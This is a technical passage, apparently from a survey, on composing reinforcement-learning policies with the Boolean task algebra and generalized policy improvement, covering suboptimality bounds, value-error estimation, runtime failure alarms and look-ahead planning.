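where G is the total reward along the route and only the final reward r(g) depends on the task. The operators then pass straight through the sum. For example, max(G + r₁, G + r₂) = G + max(r₁, r₂), which is the extended value for the "or" task. For "not", the three copies of G combine into one, and the final rewards combine as in the table.

In the corridor, "not task 1" gives g2 a value of 0.8 + (−0.2) − (−0.2) = 0.8. The values for g1 and g3 are −0.2 and −0.5, so the agent correctly heads for g2.

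The tasks obey all the laws of Boolean logic if we also assume that final rewards take only two values. If task 1 gave a reward of 0.5 at some goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, "not task 1" would also give 0.5 there, and so would "task 1 and not task 1", which should give 0 everywhere. The rules for composing values remain exact without this assumption. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) develops a more general algebra for rewards that take more than two values.

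### Tests with and without the conditions

The first of the 2020 experiments used a grid of four rooms with a goal at the centre of each. The reward was −0.1 for each step and 2 for reaching a correct goal. The agent learned two tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms, and could then solve all 16 tasks that the operators can build from them. One was "neither top nor left", which sent the agent to the bottom-right room even though neither training task rewarded reaching that room. In a version with 40 goals, seven base tasks were enough, compared with 40 for a method that only supports "or". The extended functions took more experience to learn, by a roughly constant factor.

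Nangue Tasse and colleagues also used the video game in which van Niekerk and colleagues had averaged values for "blue" and "square". Using extended Q-functions learned by neural networks, the agent collected blue squares, objects that were blue or square, and objects that were blue or square but not both.

They then deliberately broke the conditions. In the four rooms, they let tasks end in different states, added a small reward for being near a goal, and made moves slip in random directions. Over 100,000 episodes per setting, most of the 16 composed policies were optimal or very close to it. The same held in the video game when each task ended only at its own objects and the objects changed places between episodes.

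These tests were fairly mild. The extra reward was at most about 0.05 per step, half the step penalty. The slips could delay the agent but not end an episode at the wrong goal, because a goal in the four rooms counts only if the agent chooses to stay there, and that action never slipped. The results show that warning about every broken condition would often raise false alarms, but they don't show how much a broken condition can hurt performance.

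### Two value functions are enough

The 2020 method learns the universal task, the empty task and a set of base tasks, which number about log₂ of the number of goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, proved that the base tasks are redundant in deterministic environments with two final rewards.

This is because, when the agent heads for g, the extended reward depends on the task only through the reward for reaching g. That reward is the same as in the universal task if g is a desired goal, and the same as in the empty task if it isn't. The part of Q̄ for g is therefore a copy of the corresponding part of the extended Q-function for one of those two tasks. Nangue Tasse's doctoral thesis, *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (2024), had already used this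 to build extended Q-functions from a list of desired goals.

Logical operations on value functions then become operations on sets of goals. Task 1 in the corridor is the set {g1, g3} and task 2 is {g2, g3}. Their "and" is the intersection {g3}, so the agent takes the values for g3 from the universal task and the values for g1 and g2 from the empty task. Any two tasks with complementary goal sets, such as {g1} and {g2, g3}, could replace the universal and empty tasks, because each goal is wanted in one task and unwanted in the other.

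For 16 goals, this reduces the number of functions to learn from six to two. It also makes composition faster, since the agent copies stored values instead of calculating new ones. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested this in four environments:

| Environment | Result with two functions, compared with base tasks |
|---|---|
| Grids with 4, 8 or 16 goals | Higher returns early in training, the same at the end |
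| Video game with coloured shapes | Slower for the same training per network, faster for the same total training, and similar at the end |
| Office errands on a grid | Similar returns and success rates, faster composition |
| Simulated robot with continuous movement | Similar returns and success rates, faster composition |

They suspect that base tasks do worse early in training on the grids because taking maxima and minima of half-trained functions mixes incompatible values.

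An agent with only a library of base tasks might receive a task that the library can't express. The universal and empty functions let the agent express every set of goals it knows, so a warning has to detect whether the agent has the right set of goals, rather than whether it can express the task.

### Which conditions an agent can check

| Condition | When someone can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
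| Tasks share states, actions and goal states | Before deployment | Compare the task definitions |
| Rewards differ only at goals | Before deployment if the rewards exist as code, otherwise during operation | Compare the reward for each step with the one in training |
| The task is a set of known goals | Before deployment for a Boolean expression, otherwise during operation | Record which goals pay the high reward |
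| Every action has one outcome | During operation, but only to disprove it | Look for an action with two different outcomes |
| The dynamics have not changed | During operation, but only along the agent's path | Compare each outcome with the one in training |
| The stored values are optimal | Only in part | Test whether the values are consistent |
| Training found every goal | Not until the agent meets a new one | None |
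| The expression matches what the person wants | Not at all from the agent's own data | None |

The proof suggests a consistency test that needs no model and no new experience. Without discounting, the universal and empty values for a goal assume the same route to it, so they must differ by r_U − r_∅ for every state and action from which the agent can reach the goal. In the four rooms, with final rewards of 2 and −0.1, this difference is 2.1. If an action puts the goal out of reach, the difference is zero. An intermediate difference means that the values are wrong or that the agent may end up at another goal by chance. The test can miss errors, because if both values are wrong by the same amount, their difference is still correct.

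An agent should also check whether the set of desired goals is empty. A person might give it a contradictory task by mistake, such as "task 1 and not task 1". No goal in the corridor satisfies this, but every goal still has a score, so the agent walks to g1 or g2 because they are nearest. This is silent approximation even though every condition of the theorem holds. In the thesis, Nangue Tasse notes the same behaviour in a robot that packs objects, whose optimal policy for a meaningless composition is to reach any end state.

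A desired goal can also be so far away that an undesired goal has a higher value. If the passage to g3 took 13 steps, g3 would be worth 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, and the agent would go to g1 or g2 instead, which are worth −0.2. That choice is optimal for the reward but doesn't satisfy "task 1 and task 2". The agent can easily catch this before moving by checking whether the goal with the highest extended value is in the desired set.

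### When outcomes are random

When outcomes are random, "or", "and" and "not" still produce the correct extended values for each goal g, because the extended reward for g still depends only on the reward for reaching g. The last step, where the agent picks the best single goal, can fail because the best action may be one that could lead to any of several acceptable goals.

In Nangue Tasse's example with three actions, goals g1 and g2 each give a reward of 1, g3 gives 0, and the penalty for reaching a goal other than the intended one is also 0.

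| Action | Chance of g1, g2, g3 | Composed score | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| a₂ | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| a₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent takes a₁ or a₂ because each has a 60 percent chance of reaching one particular goal. Its average reward is 0.8, although a₃ always leads to a rewarded goal.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that storing a few more policies can't fix this in general. Their counterexample has one start state and one action for every non-empty set of goals. The action for a set of k goals has a penalty of 0.5/k² and leads to one of those goals at random. Suppose there are three goals and two of them give a reward of 1. The action for exactly those two has a return of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. The action for only one of them has a return of 0.5 because its penalty is larger, and the action for all three averages about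 0.61 because it sometimes leads to the third goal. Each non-empty set of desired goals therefore has its own best action. With n goals there are 2ⁿ − 1 such actions, which is 1,023 for ten goals and about a trillion for 40.

However, the counterexample is about the number of policies, not the size of the loss. An agent that composes goal by goal always takes the action for a single desired goal and earns 0.5. The best possible return is below 1, so the agent loses less than 0.5 no matter how many goals there are.

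The agent can also bound its loss. The highest composed score is a lower limit on the agent's return, by the same reasoning as the improvement guarantee for GPI. The ordinary optimal value of the universal task is an upper limit on the best possible return, since no task gives higher rewards. With three actions, the limits are 0.6 and 1, so the certified gap is 0.4, while the true gap is 0.2. A large penalty makes the certified gap much wider. With a penalty of −10, the score for a₁ falls to 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, although the agent's return is still 0.8. The upper limit can also cause false alarms. In the corridor it would be 0.8, because g1 and g2 are near, although the best possible return for "task 1 and task 2" is 0.5.

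In their 16-goal grid, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof raised the chance of a slip from 0 to 0.5, retraining all the value functions each time. Both ways of composing were close to optimal when slips were rare and did worse when they were common. The base-task method declined faster, especially on expressions with many negations. At a slip probability of 0.5, it scored on average 0.51 below the goal-set method when 20 to 40 percent of the terms were negated, and 1.34 below when 60 to 80 percent were. In the video game, where only one of the five test tasks used negation, the two methods did equally well.

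### How much an error can cost

The Boolean task algebra's theorem guarantees that the composed policy is optimal if its condition holds. If the condition fails, the theorem puts no limit on the loss, though later work provides limits for some failures.

Nangue Tasse's thesis covers how errors in learned values affect composed ones. If every stored value is within ε of the truth, the values for "or" and "and" are too, because the maximum or minimum of two numbers can't have a larger error than the less accurate of the two. The value for "not" can be off by up to 3ε, since it combines three learned numbers. This fits the results on negation in the 16-goal grid. The goal-set method copies values without combining them, so its error stays within ε for every expression.

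The thesis also proposes a different rule for "not". For each state, goal and action, the agent checks whether its learned value is closer to the universal or the empty value, and switches to the other one. The thesis bounds this rule's error by ε, but the proof assumes that learning errors never make the agent switch the wrong way. This is guaranteed only if ε is less than a quarter of the difference between the true universal and empty values. For example, suppose the true empty value is 0, the true universal value is 1 and ε = 0.3. An undesired goal could have a learned value of 0.3, while the learned empty and universal values are −0.3 and 0.7. The goal's learned value is then closer to the universal one, so the agent gives "not" a value of −0.3 when the correct value is 1.

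A theorem from *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition*, which the thesis restates, also covers tasks that the library can't express. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. In a deterministic environment, the composed value is within ε of the true value if the Boolean expression picks out exactly the desired goals, and within R + ε otherwise. If the values are exact, acting on the wrong set of goals can therefore reduce the agent's return by at most 2R, as with imperfectly fitted final rewards.

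With random outcomes, the limit on the loss is

2/(1 − γ) · [(m + k)R + ε],

where m is 1 if the expression picks out the wrong goals and 0 if not, and k is 0 if the task has exactly one desired goal and 1 otherwise. In the example with three actions, the expression is right but there are two desired goals. With γ = 0.95, the limit is 40, compared with a true loss of about 0.2. The formula also gives the same result whether the expression gets one goal wrong or all of them, so it is hardly more informative than the yes-or-no condition.

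The same work includes an algorithm, SOPGOL, that comes close to a runtime warning. As the agent tries a new task, SOPGOL records which goals give the high reward. It then builds a Boolean expression from the agent's library tasks and tests whether the expression reproduces the record. In one experiment, the agent had learned to fetch green objects, blue objects, yellow objects and keys, and its new task was to fetch a yellow box. The best expression it could find was "yellow, and not green, blue or a key", which also includes yellow balls. SOPGOL detected the mismatch and trained a new policy. The check can't detect a mismatch at a goal the agent hasn't reached yet.

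### Sequences of goals

Many instructions, such as "bring coffee to the office and never break a decoration", have an order. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) extended the algebra to these tasks. The method translates the instruction into a small state machine that tracks progress. In each stage, the agent composes a policy from the goals it should reach and the events it must avoid.

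They proved that the agent completes the task if the environment is deterministic and the agent can meet the requirement of every stage from any state. But the policy is optimal only within each stage. Suppose the agent must bring coffee to an office ten steps to the right, with one coffee machine two steps to the left and another three steps to the right. The agent goes to the nearer machine and needs 2 + 12 = 14 steps, although it could have picked up coffee on the way to the office and needed only ten. The loss is greater when the way back from the nearer machine is longer, and the theorem does not limit this loss.

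In an office grid, the composed policies were nearly optimal on four errands without further training, including one so long that ordinary Q-learning failed to learn it. In the video game, where neural networks had learned the values, the composed policies were also close to optimal on average. However, on the hardest tasks, such as repeatedly collecting blue objects or squares but never blue squares, small errors in successive stages sometimes added up to a failure. If each stage succeeded 98 percent of the time, for example, an agent would complete 20 stages in a row only about 67 percent of the time, and a monitor that tests each stage separately might find nothing unusual.

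## Value errors, thresholds and false alarms: turning a bound into a working alarm

In the video game with coloured shapes, small errors in learned values caused some long sequences of composed policies to fail. Most of the bounds account for such errors through the value error ε, so an agent needs a figure for ε before it can calculate those bounds. It also needs an alarm threshold and a way to detect when its figures are wrong.

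### Where value errors enter the bounds

When the library's values are inexact, the guarantee that Barreto and colleagues proved for the GPI policy π becomes

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^{πᵢ}(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

Here ε is the largest error over all states, actions and library policies, including any error from the fitted task vector. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a feature equals 1 at every step, so its successor feature is 100. An error of 0.01 in that feature's weight changes the value by 1. The penalty is then 2 × 1/(1 − 0.99) = 200, which is twice the largest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

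The certified gap is less sensitive to value errors because it depends only on the errors in the state where the agent computes it, without the factor of 1/(1 − γ). If every learned value in the rich world may be off by up to 0.25, the bracket for (0.5, 0.5) at the start widens from 5–10 to 4.75–10.25, and the gap grows from 5 to 5.5.

However, this gap applies to an agent that picks the best stored policy and follows it throughout. With inexact values, GPI can do worse than the best stored policy, so its gap must also include the penalty. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is 2 × 0.25/0.1 = 5, and the total gap is 10.5.

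No agent can observe the largest error over all states. To find the error of a single stored value, it would have to start in the corresponding state, take the corresponding action, then follow the policy, and average the returns over many such runs. A grid with 100 states, 4 actions and 12 library policies has 4,800 of these values, and a continuous environment has infinitely many. The errors are also likely to be largest where the policies rarely went in training, such as the entrance to the third loop.

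### Estimating the error

The most direct way to estimate a library policy's value is to run it from the start state and average its returns. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from its expected value. If returns lie within a range of 10, 1,000 runs give a margin of 10 × √(ln 40/2,000) = 0.43 at 95 percent confidence. A margin of 0.1 takes about 18,400 runs. If the agent records the total of each feature, it can reuse the same runs for a new task by multiplying the totals by the new task vector.

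This covers only the start state. Estimating all 4,800 values in the small grid at 1,000 runs each would take 4.8 million runs, and the margin would grow to 0.78 if all the estimates had to hold at once.

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from data that another policy collected, so it needs no new runs. *PERRY* (2025) offers two ways to get confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data. All such methods need data that cover what the evaluated policy would do. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) handles single-step problems by discarding some of the data so that the rest resemble the evaluated policy's choices, but the smaller sample widens the intervals. Longer tasks would lose much more data. If the policy that collected the data agrees with the evaluated one half the time, only about one trajectory in a million agrees for 20 steps.

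Kim and colleagues suggest estimating ε with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same values separately. Where the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) compared ensembles of 4 and 10 value networks on a simulated hopping robot. The larger ensemble estimated uncertainty more accurately but took much more computation. Agreement is weak evidence that a value is right, because if no policy entered the third loop in training, even ten networks can agree on the same wrong value for it.

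*A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a standard deviation to every estimate. By its formula, an error limit with 95 percent confidence is about 2.4 standard deviations for one point and at least 4.9 for 10,000 points together. This limit is closer to the ε in the theorems than an ensemble's disagreement is, but it holds only if the true successor features behave like a sample from the chosen Gaussian process.

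The Bellman residual is an unreliable substitute for ε, even though the agent can compute it without knowing the true values. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that smaller residuals at every state and action do not guarantee a smaller value error at any of them. Suppose γ = 0.99 and one estimate is too high by 10 everywhere. The errors in successive states nearly cancel, leaving a residual of 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. Another estimate has errors alternating between 0.1 and −0.1 along the policy's path. Its residual is about 0.2, although its errors are a hundredth the size.

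Residuals are still useful for comparing training methods. In *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026) trained successor features in five simulated domains using the standard method, which treats the one-step look-ahead as a fixed target during each update, and a new method that also adjusts the target. The standard method's squared residuals were 5 to 46 times as large, and its libraries did worse with GPI. Their average scores were 0.41 in a four-room grid and 38.7 with a two-joint arm, compared with 3.38 and 71.7 for the new method. Both methods' libraries had the same tasks, so a warning based on distances between task vectors would have been the same for both.

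### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a limit by ranking past results. Suppose an agent makes 19 test runs and records the difference between the predicted and actual return in each. If the next run is exchangeable with these, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the largest error. The chance that the next error exceeds all 19 recorded ones is therefore at most 1 in 20, so the largest recorded error is a 95 percent limit. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its alarm threshold in the same way, at the highest score from 19 successful runs. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) extends the approach to intervals for a policy's return.

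The result is a limit for one run, whereas ε covers every state. Its guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets (*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, 2026). With any one set of 19 runs, there is about a 14 percent chance (0.9¹⁹) that later runs will exceed the limit more than 10 percent of the time.

Exchangeability is the harder condition to meet. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that wear, sensor drift and changed surroundings violate it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that it holds only approximately when the calibration runs come from other tasks. This is always the case for an agent that composes policies, because its calibration runs come from library policies on library tasks, while the run it has to judge comes from a GPI policy on a new task.

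### How an underestimated error silences an alarm

Suppose the agent in the rich world has learned (10, 2.8) instead of (10, 0) as the successor features of entering the A loop. On the library task (1, 0), both give a value of 10. The agent runs the policy on that task, gets the return it predicted, and sets ε to 0.

On the new task (0.5, 0.5), the stored value is 6.4, but the true value is still 5. No return in the rich world can exceed 8, so the agent gets:

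| | With ε = 0 | With the correct ε of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 6.4 | 5 |
| Upper limit | 8 | 8 |
| Certified gap | 1.6 | 3 |

If the alarm threshold is 2, the agent gives no warning. It enters the A loop and earns 5, although 7.2 was available. With the correct ε, the alarm would have gone off.

The agent missed the evidence in the test run because it compared only the returns. Comparing each feature would have shown that it expected 2.8 of the second feature and collected none.

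### Misses and false alarms

Counting an alarm's mistakes requires choosing a tolerance, the largest suboptimality gap considered acceptable. A miss occurs when the gap is above the tolerance and no alarm goes off. A false alarm occurs when an alarm goes off but the gap is within the tolerance.

If the agent raises an alarm whenever a valid upper bound on the gap exceeds the tolerance, it cannot miss a gap above the tolerance, because the true gap is never larger than the bound. The alarm's only mistakes are false alarms, which happen because the bound is loose. In the poor world, the true gap is 0 but the certified gap from stored values is 5, so the alarm is false for any tolerance below 5.

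A miss therefore means some assumption was wrong. The agent may have underestimated ε, as above, or stopped training a library policy too early. The reward may have a residual the agent never measured, or the dynamics may have changed. The agent can also accept some misses by setting the threshold above the tolerance. If the tolerance is 1 and the threshold is 3, an alarm based on a valid bound can miss only gaps between 1 and 3.

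Conformal alarms have the opposite guarantee. Calibrating them on successful runs limits the rate of false alarms but does not ensure that they detect any failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* defends this choice by arguing that people will not use a system that often raises false alarms.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem if failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks exceed the tolerance, and the alarm goes off for 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. That gives 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three quarters of the alarms are false.

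One line of research builds estimation error into the bound. *Policy Certificates* (2018) describes algorithms that report before each episode how far their current policy could be from optimal. They use the data collected so far to compute an optimistic estimate of the best possible value and a pessimistic estimate of their own policy's value. With high probability, the true gap is no larger than the difference between the two estimates. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using such certificates to decide whether to deploy a policy. These certificates work like the certified gap but don't require a separate guess for ε. However, the original algorithms need a table of states, so they would not work for a robot that sees through a camera.

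### Choosing the threshold

An absolute threshold, such as a gap of 2, is easy to interpret if the rewards have real units like money or minutes. But it has to change with the scale of the rewards, because multiplying the rewards by 10 also multiplies the gap by 10.

The η rule avoids this by dividing the gap by the size of the lower limit, but the ratio fails when the lower limit is near zero. If the limits are 0.01 and 0.05, the ratio is 4 and an alarm goes off over a loss of at most 0.04. If the lower limit is zero, the ratio is undefined. Both cases can easily happen in tasks that mix rewards and penalties.

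An agent can instead divide the gap by the range of possible returns, (largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − γ). Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor or adding the same constant to each does not change this ratio. In the rich world, a gap of 3 is 37.5 percent of the range.

The range of possible returns is a misleading scale when large rewards are rare. In Barreto and colleagues' four-room environment, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95 give a range of 40. An agent could earn at most about 4 on an average task, so even losing all of it would amount to only 10 percent of the range. In such tasks, the spread of returns that the library policies earned is a better scale.

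Robot monitors often require a score to stay high for some time before raising an alarm. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) chooses a threshold that a small, fixed share of successful runs would exceed, and raises an alarm only when the score stays above it for three frames, so that a single noisy frame can't cause one. This would be the wrong rule for a certified gap. In the rich world, the gap drops to zero as soon as the agent has entered the A loop, so an alarm that waited for three steps would never go off.

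### What to compute once and what to repeat

| When | What the agent computes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| When the task arrives | Reward residual, weights on library tasks, certified gap at the start | A fit and one linear program |
| In each state, before acting | Limits for each action | A few multiplications per action |
| In each state, if the agent has a model | Bellman residual for each action | One prediction per action |
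| After each step | Features and rewards received so far | A few additions |

Solving the linear program again for every action in every state, as Kim and colleagues do to get the tightest limits, could take a lot of computation. The agent in their DeepMind Lab test had 45 possible actions, so a run of 1,000 steps could require solving 45,000 linear programs.

To reduce computation, the agent can solve the program once, keep the weights, and multiply them by the stored values in each new state. These limits stay valid because the program's constraints require only that the weighted library tasks add up to the new task. The constraints do not depend on the state, so weights that satisfy them at the start satisfy them everywhere. The reused limits may be looser than the best available, so the agent could solve the program again only when one exceeds the threshold.

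### Checking the promised return

The lower limit is the minimum the agent should earn, so the agent can check it if it receives rewards during operation. In the silenced alarm above, the agent expects at least 6.4 but collects only 0.5 at every step. After eight steps, it can no longer reach 6.4, even if it earns the highest reward, 0.8, at every later step. If the environment is deterministic, this proves that the stored value was wrong. The proof comes too late to help that run, but the agent can correct its library.

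A return lower than the agent expected can also reveal changed dynamics, such as a slippery floor. The bound of Nikulski and colleagues is usually too loose to help with such changes. But the check can't detect the original failure in the rich world, because the agent gets the return it expects there.

When outcomes are random, one bad run is weak evidence that a bound has failed. With a return range of 10, the average of 30 runs has to be at least 2.2 below the promised return before Hoeffding's inequality rules out chance at the 5 percent level. Repeating the test makes false alarms more likely. Thirty independent tests at that level would have a 79 percent chance of producing at least one.

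Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, designed more sensitive tests for a fixed policy. They record the policy's rewards over many reference episodes, then use the variances and correlations of those rewards to give noisy time steps less weight. To set the threshold, they draw whole episodes at random from the reference data, simulate complete series of tests, and pick the level at which 5 percent of the simulated series raise an alarm.

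They tried this on a simulated pendulum, a running robot and a walking humanoid. The false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5 percent per 30 or 50 episodes. When they raised the penalty for applying force, their tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. A test on the plain average did poorly, and on the pendulum it missed the change even when the penalty had tripled.

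The weighting can also make the test fail, as it did with a longer pendulum, where some rewards fell while the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly. Running the weighted test alongside two standard tests solved the problem with little loss of sensitivity elsewhere.

These tests need reference episodes. The main experiments used between 3,000 and 10,000, although 300 gave reasonable results for the running robot. An agent that follows a single library policy can compute reference rewards for a new task by multiplying the features recorded in training by the new task vector. A GPI policy that switches between library policies has no recorded episodes, so the agent would have to collect some first.

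### The signals in the rich and poor worlds

The table shows each signal at the start state, with exact values. In the last row, the agent has completed its run.

| Signal | Rich world | Poor world |
|---|---|---|
| True suboptimality gap | 2.2 | 0 |
| Largest reward residual | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to the nearest library task | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distance bound | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Reward form of the distance bound | 10 | 10 |
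| Certified gap | 5 | 5 |
| Certified gap with the ceiling on returns | 3 | 0 |
| Certified gap after one look-ahead | 2.2 | 0 |
| Largest Bellman residual | 2.7 | 0 |
| Predicted return minus actual return | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, three signals are correct in both worlds: the certified gap with the ceiling, the certified gap after a look-ahead, and the Bellman residual. Each uses information that the other signals lack, either the largest reward on any transition or where each action leads. Both forms of the distance bound and the plain certified gap give a false alarm in the poor world. The reward residual and the return check miss the failure in the rich world.

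Value errors can bring back the false alarm. If the agent allows for an ε of 0.25 in the poor world, the GPI penalty raises the certified gap with the ceiling from 0 to 5.25, which is more than the agent could lose, and triggers the alarm. If the agent instead commits to the best stored policy, the gap rises only to 0.25 and there is no alarm. GPI often earns more than any stored policy, but its performance is harder to certify when the values are inexact.

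### Evidence from failure detection on robots

A search of arXiv found no study that measured detection and false-alarm rates for any of these bounds during operation, or that compared the bounds with detectors of unfamiliar inputs or learned failure predictors. The closest results are the library sizes reported by Nemecek and Parr and the finding that constrained GPI changed roughly one in five actions.

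Robotics researchers have tested other kinds of alarm. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, trained two copies of a robot policy and used the disagreement between them as a failure signal. They compared it with other methods, including detectors of unfamiliar camera images, on tasks that included simulations and a real arm working with fruit or a pan in the background. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm.

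| Signal | Balanced accuracy | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between policies | 72% | 81% |
| Best detector of unfamiliar images | 64% | 58% |

If both columns cover the same runs, disagreement detected about 63 percent of failures and the image detector about 70 percent. But disagreement raised fewer than half as many false alarms, because robots often succeed in unfamiliar scenes. It also took more computation. Two copies added 89 milliseconds to each decision on the real arm, and four added 251 milliseconds but raised balanced accuracy there from 73 to 78 percent.

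An alarm can also combine two signals. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions as signals. An alarm that requires both can't go off more often than one that uses either signal alone at the same threshold, so it has no more false alarms, but it may miss more failures.

Learned failure predictors become less accurate when the task changes. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, replayed 434 recorded runs of four policies on real robot arms and switched the task or the policy without signalling the change to the monitor. They measured how often the monitor gave a failing run a higher score than a successful run of the same task, where chance is 50 percent. A monitor trained before deployment did so 62 percent of the time on its original task and 53.6 percent after a switch. Refitting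 its last layer after each run, using only whether the run had succeeded, raised the rate after a switch to 65.6 percent. An agent that composes a new policy for each task would face such a switch every time.

Jadhav and colleagues also adjust the alarm threshold after each successful run, raising it if there was a false alarm and lowering it slightly otherwise. In simulation, this kept the false-alarm rate near its target of 10 percent, except when two kinds of change happened together. The rule guarantees that, after 1,000 successful runs, the overall false-alarm rate is within about 2 percentage points of the target, though the rate may be higher under some conditions.

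Their results show that a high detection rate can be misleading. In one set of simulated tasks, every failing run lasted until the time limit, so an alarm based only on elapsed time would have detected every failure there, with a false-alarm rate of about 10 percent.

These rates don't carry over directly to the bounds, because the studies count failed tasks, not suboptimal ones. A robot can complete a task by a very inefficient route, and a task can fail even under the best possible policy. The surgical study also counts a failure as detected only if the score is above the threshold at or after the moment when things start to go wrong, so a warning given only before the first step would not count.

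These alarms should also work in different situations from the bounds. In the rich world, the agent stays in familiar states and does what it learned to do, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not go off. Conversely, the certified gap does not change when a strange object appears on the table.

Suboptimality is harder to test because the agent gets no label for it. A robot can usually tell whether it dropped the object, but an agent that earns a return of 5 doesn't learn that 7.2 was available. A researcher can get the label by training an optimal policy for each test task. Nemecek and Parr already had such policies for their Gridworld tasks, so they could have measured the missing detection rates in the same experiment.

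An alarm with good detection rates may still not be worth having. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates robot monitors together with the interventions their alarms trigger. It returns the robot to a saved state, tries the intervention, and measures the cost of completing the task. By that standard, a correct alarm has no value if nothing the agent can do next would improve the result.

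## What to do after a warning: add a policy, plan ahead, or hand the task back

An agent can respond to an alarm in several ways, which have different drawbacks. Planning ahead requires only computation, provided the agent has a model of the environment. Training a new policy takes many more interactions with the environment. Handing the task back takes up someone's time and may leave the task undone.

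### Planning a few steps ahead

*Multi-Step Generalized Policy Improvement by Leveraging Approximate Models* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) combines GPI with a short search. The agent uses its model to find the best way to act for h steps, scoring the states it would then reach by their GPI values. It takes the first action of the best plan and searches again from the next state. In the notation of the look-ahead test, it picks the action with the highest TʰQ_max(s, a). With h = 0 this is ordinary GPI, and as h grows it approaches full planning.

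With h = 1, the agent scores each action by its looked-ahead value, which is 7.2 for C in the rich world, so it goes through the hallway to the third loop and earns the optimal return. In the poor world, it still correctly takes A or B. An agent that raises an alarm from the Bellman residual has already made this calculation and so has found the better action.

Planning one step ahead is not always enough. In the version of the rich world with a second hallway, it still earns 5, while planning two steps ahead earns 6.48.

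When the stored values and the model are inexact, the guarantee is

Q^π(s, a) ≥ TʰQ_max(s, a) − 2/(1 − γ) · [γʰε + (1 − γʰ)K], where K = (ε_r + γε_p·v_max)/(1 − γ).

Here Q_max uses the true library values, ε is the value error, ε_r is the largest error in the model's rewards, ε_p is the largest total error in its next-state probabilities, and v_max is the largest optimal action-value. As h grows, TʰQ_max rises towards the optimal value. The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of ε and K, so planning more steps ahead reduces the penalty only if K is smaller than ε. If γ is 0.9, the model's rewards are exact and v_max is 8, as in the rich world, then K is 72ε_p. If ε is 0.25, a model that puts 0.2 percent of the probability on the wrong next state is enough to make K larger than ε.

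Alegre and colleagues also bound the suboptimality gap, but their bound includes the full distance between task vectors no matter how far the agent plans. Their guarantee implies a tighter bound when the values and model are exact. Each step of look-ahead then multiplies the largest possible gap by γ, so after h steps the gap is at most γʰ times the distance bound. This is still loose in the rich world, where it takes 30 steps to bring the distance bound of 16 below a tenth of the optimal return, although one step is enough to act optimally.

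The experiments used models learned from experience. In a four-room grid with some random moves, returns rose with the planning horizon h. Two steps of planning with GPI scores at the end matched 20 steps of planning without them. The team then added random noise to the stored successor features. Ordinary GPI failed badly at every noise level, but an agent that planned far enough ahead did nearly as well as it had without noise.

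Planning also beat GPI with a simulated two-joint arm and with a robot that pushes a block, on tasks that mostly mixed rewards and penalties. Kim and colleagues' constrained GPI did not significantly improve performance on these tasks. In block pushing, planning did slightly worse at intermediate values of h, probably because of model errors, but still did better than GPI.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. With four actions, there are about a million ten-step sequences, although in a small grid many of them pass through the same cells, so the agent can reuse its calculations.

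The model also has to be accurate for actions that the library policies never take. *AnyGoal* (2026) points out that a model trained only on one policy's runs can have zero training error while ignoring the action, because it only has to predict what that policy does next. Neither library policy takes C at the start of the rich world, so their runs alone provide no evidence of where C leads.

An agent can also plan over whole policies instead of single actions. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict where an agent will be after following a policy for many steps. The agent uses these models to score plans that follow one policy for a while and then switch to another. GPI is the special case in which the agent chooses one action freely and then follows a single policy.

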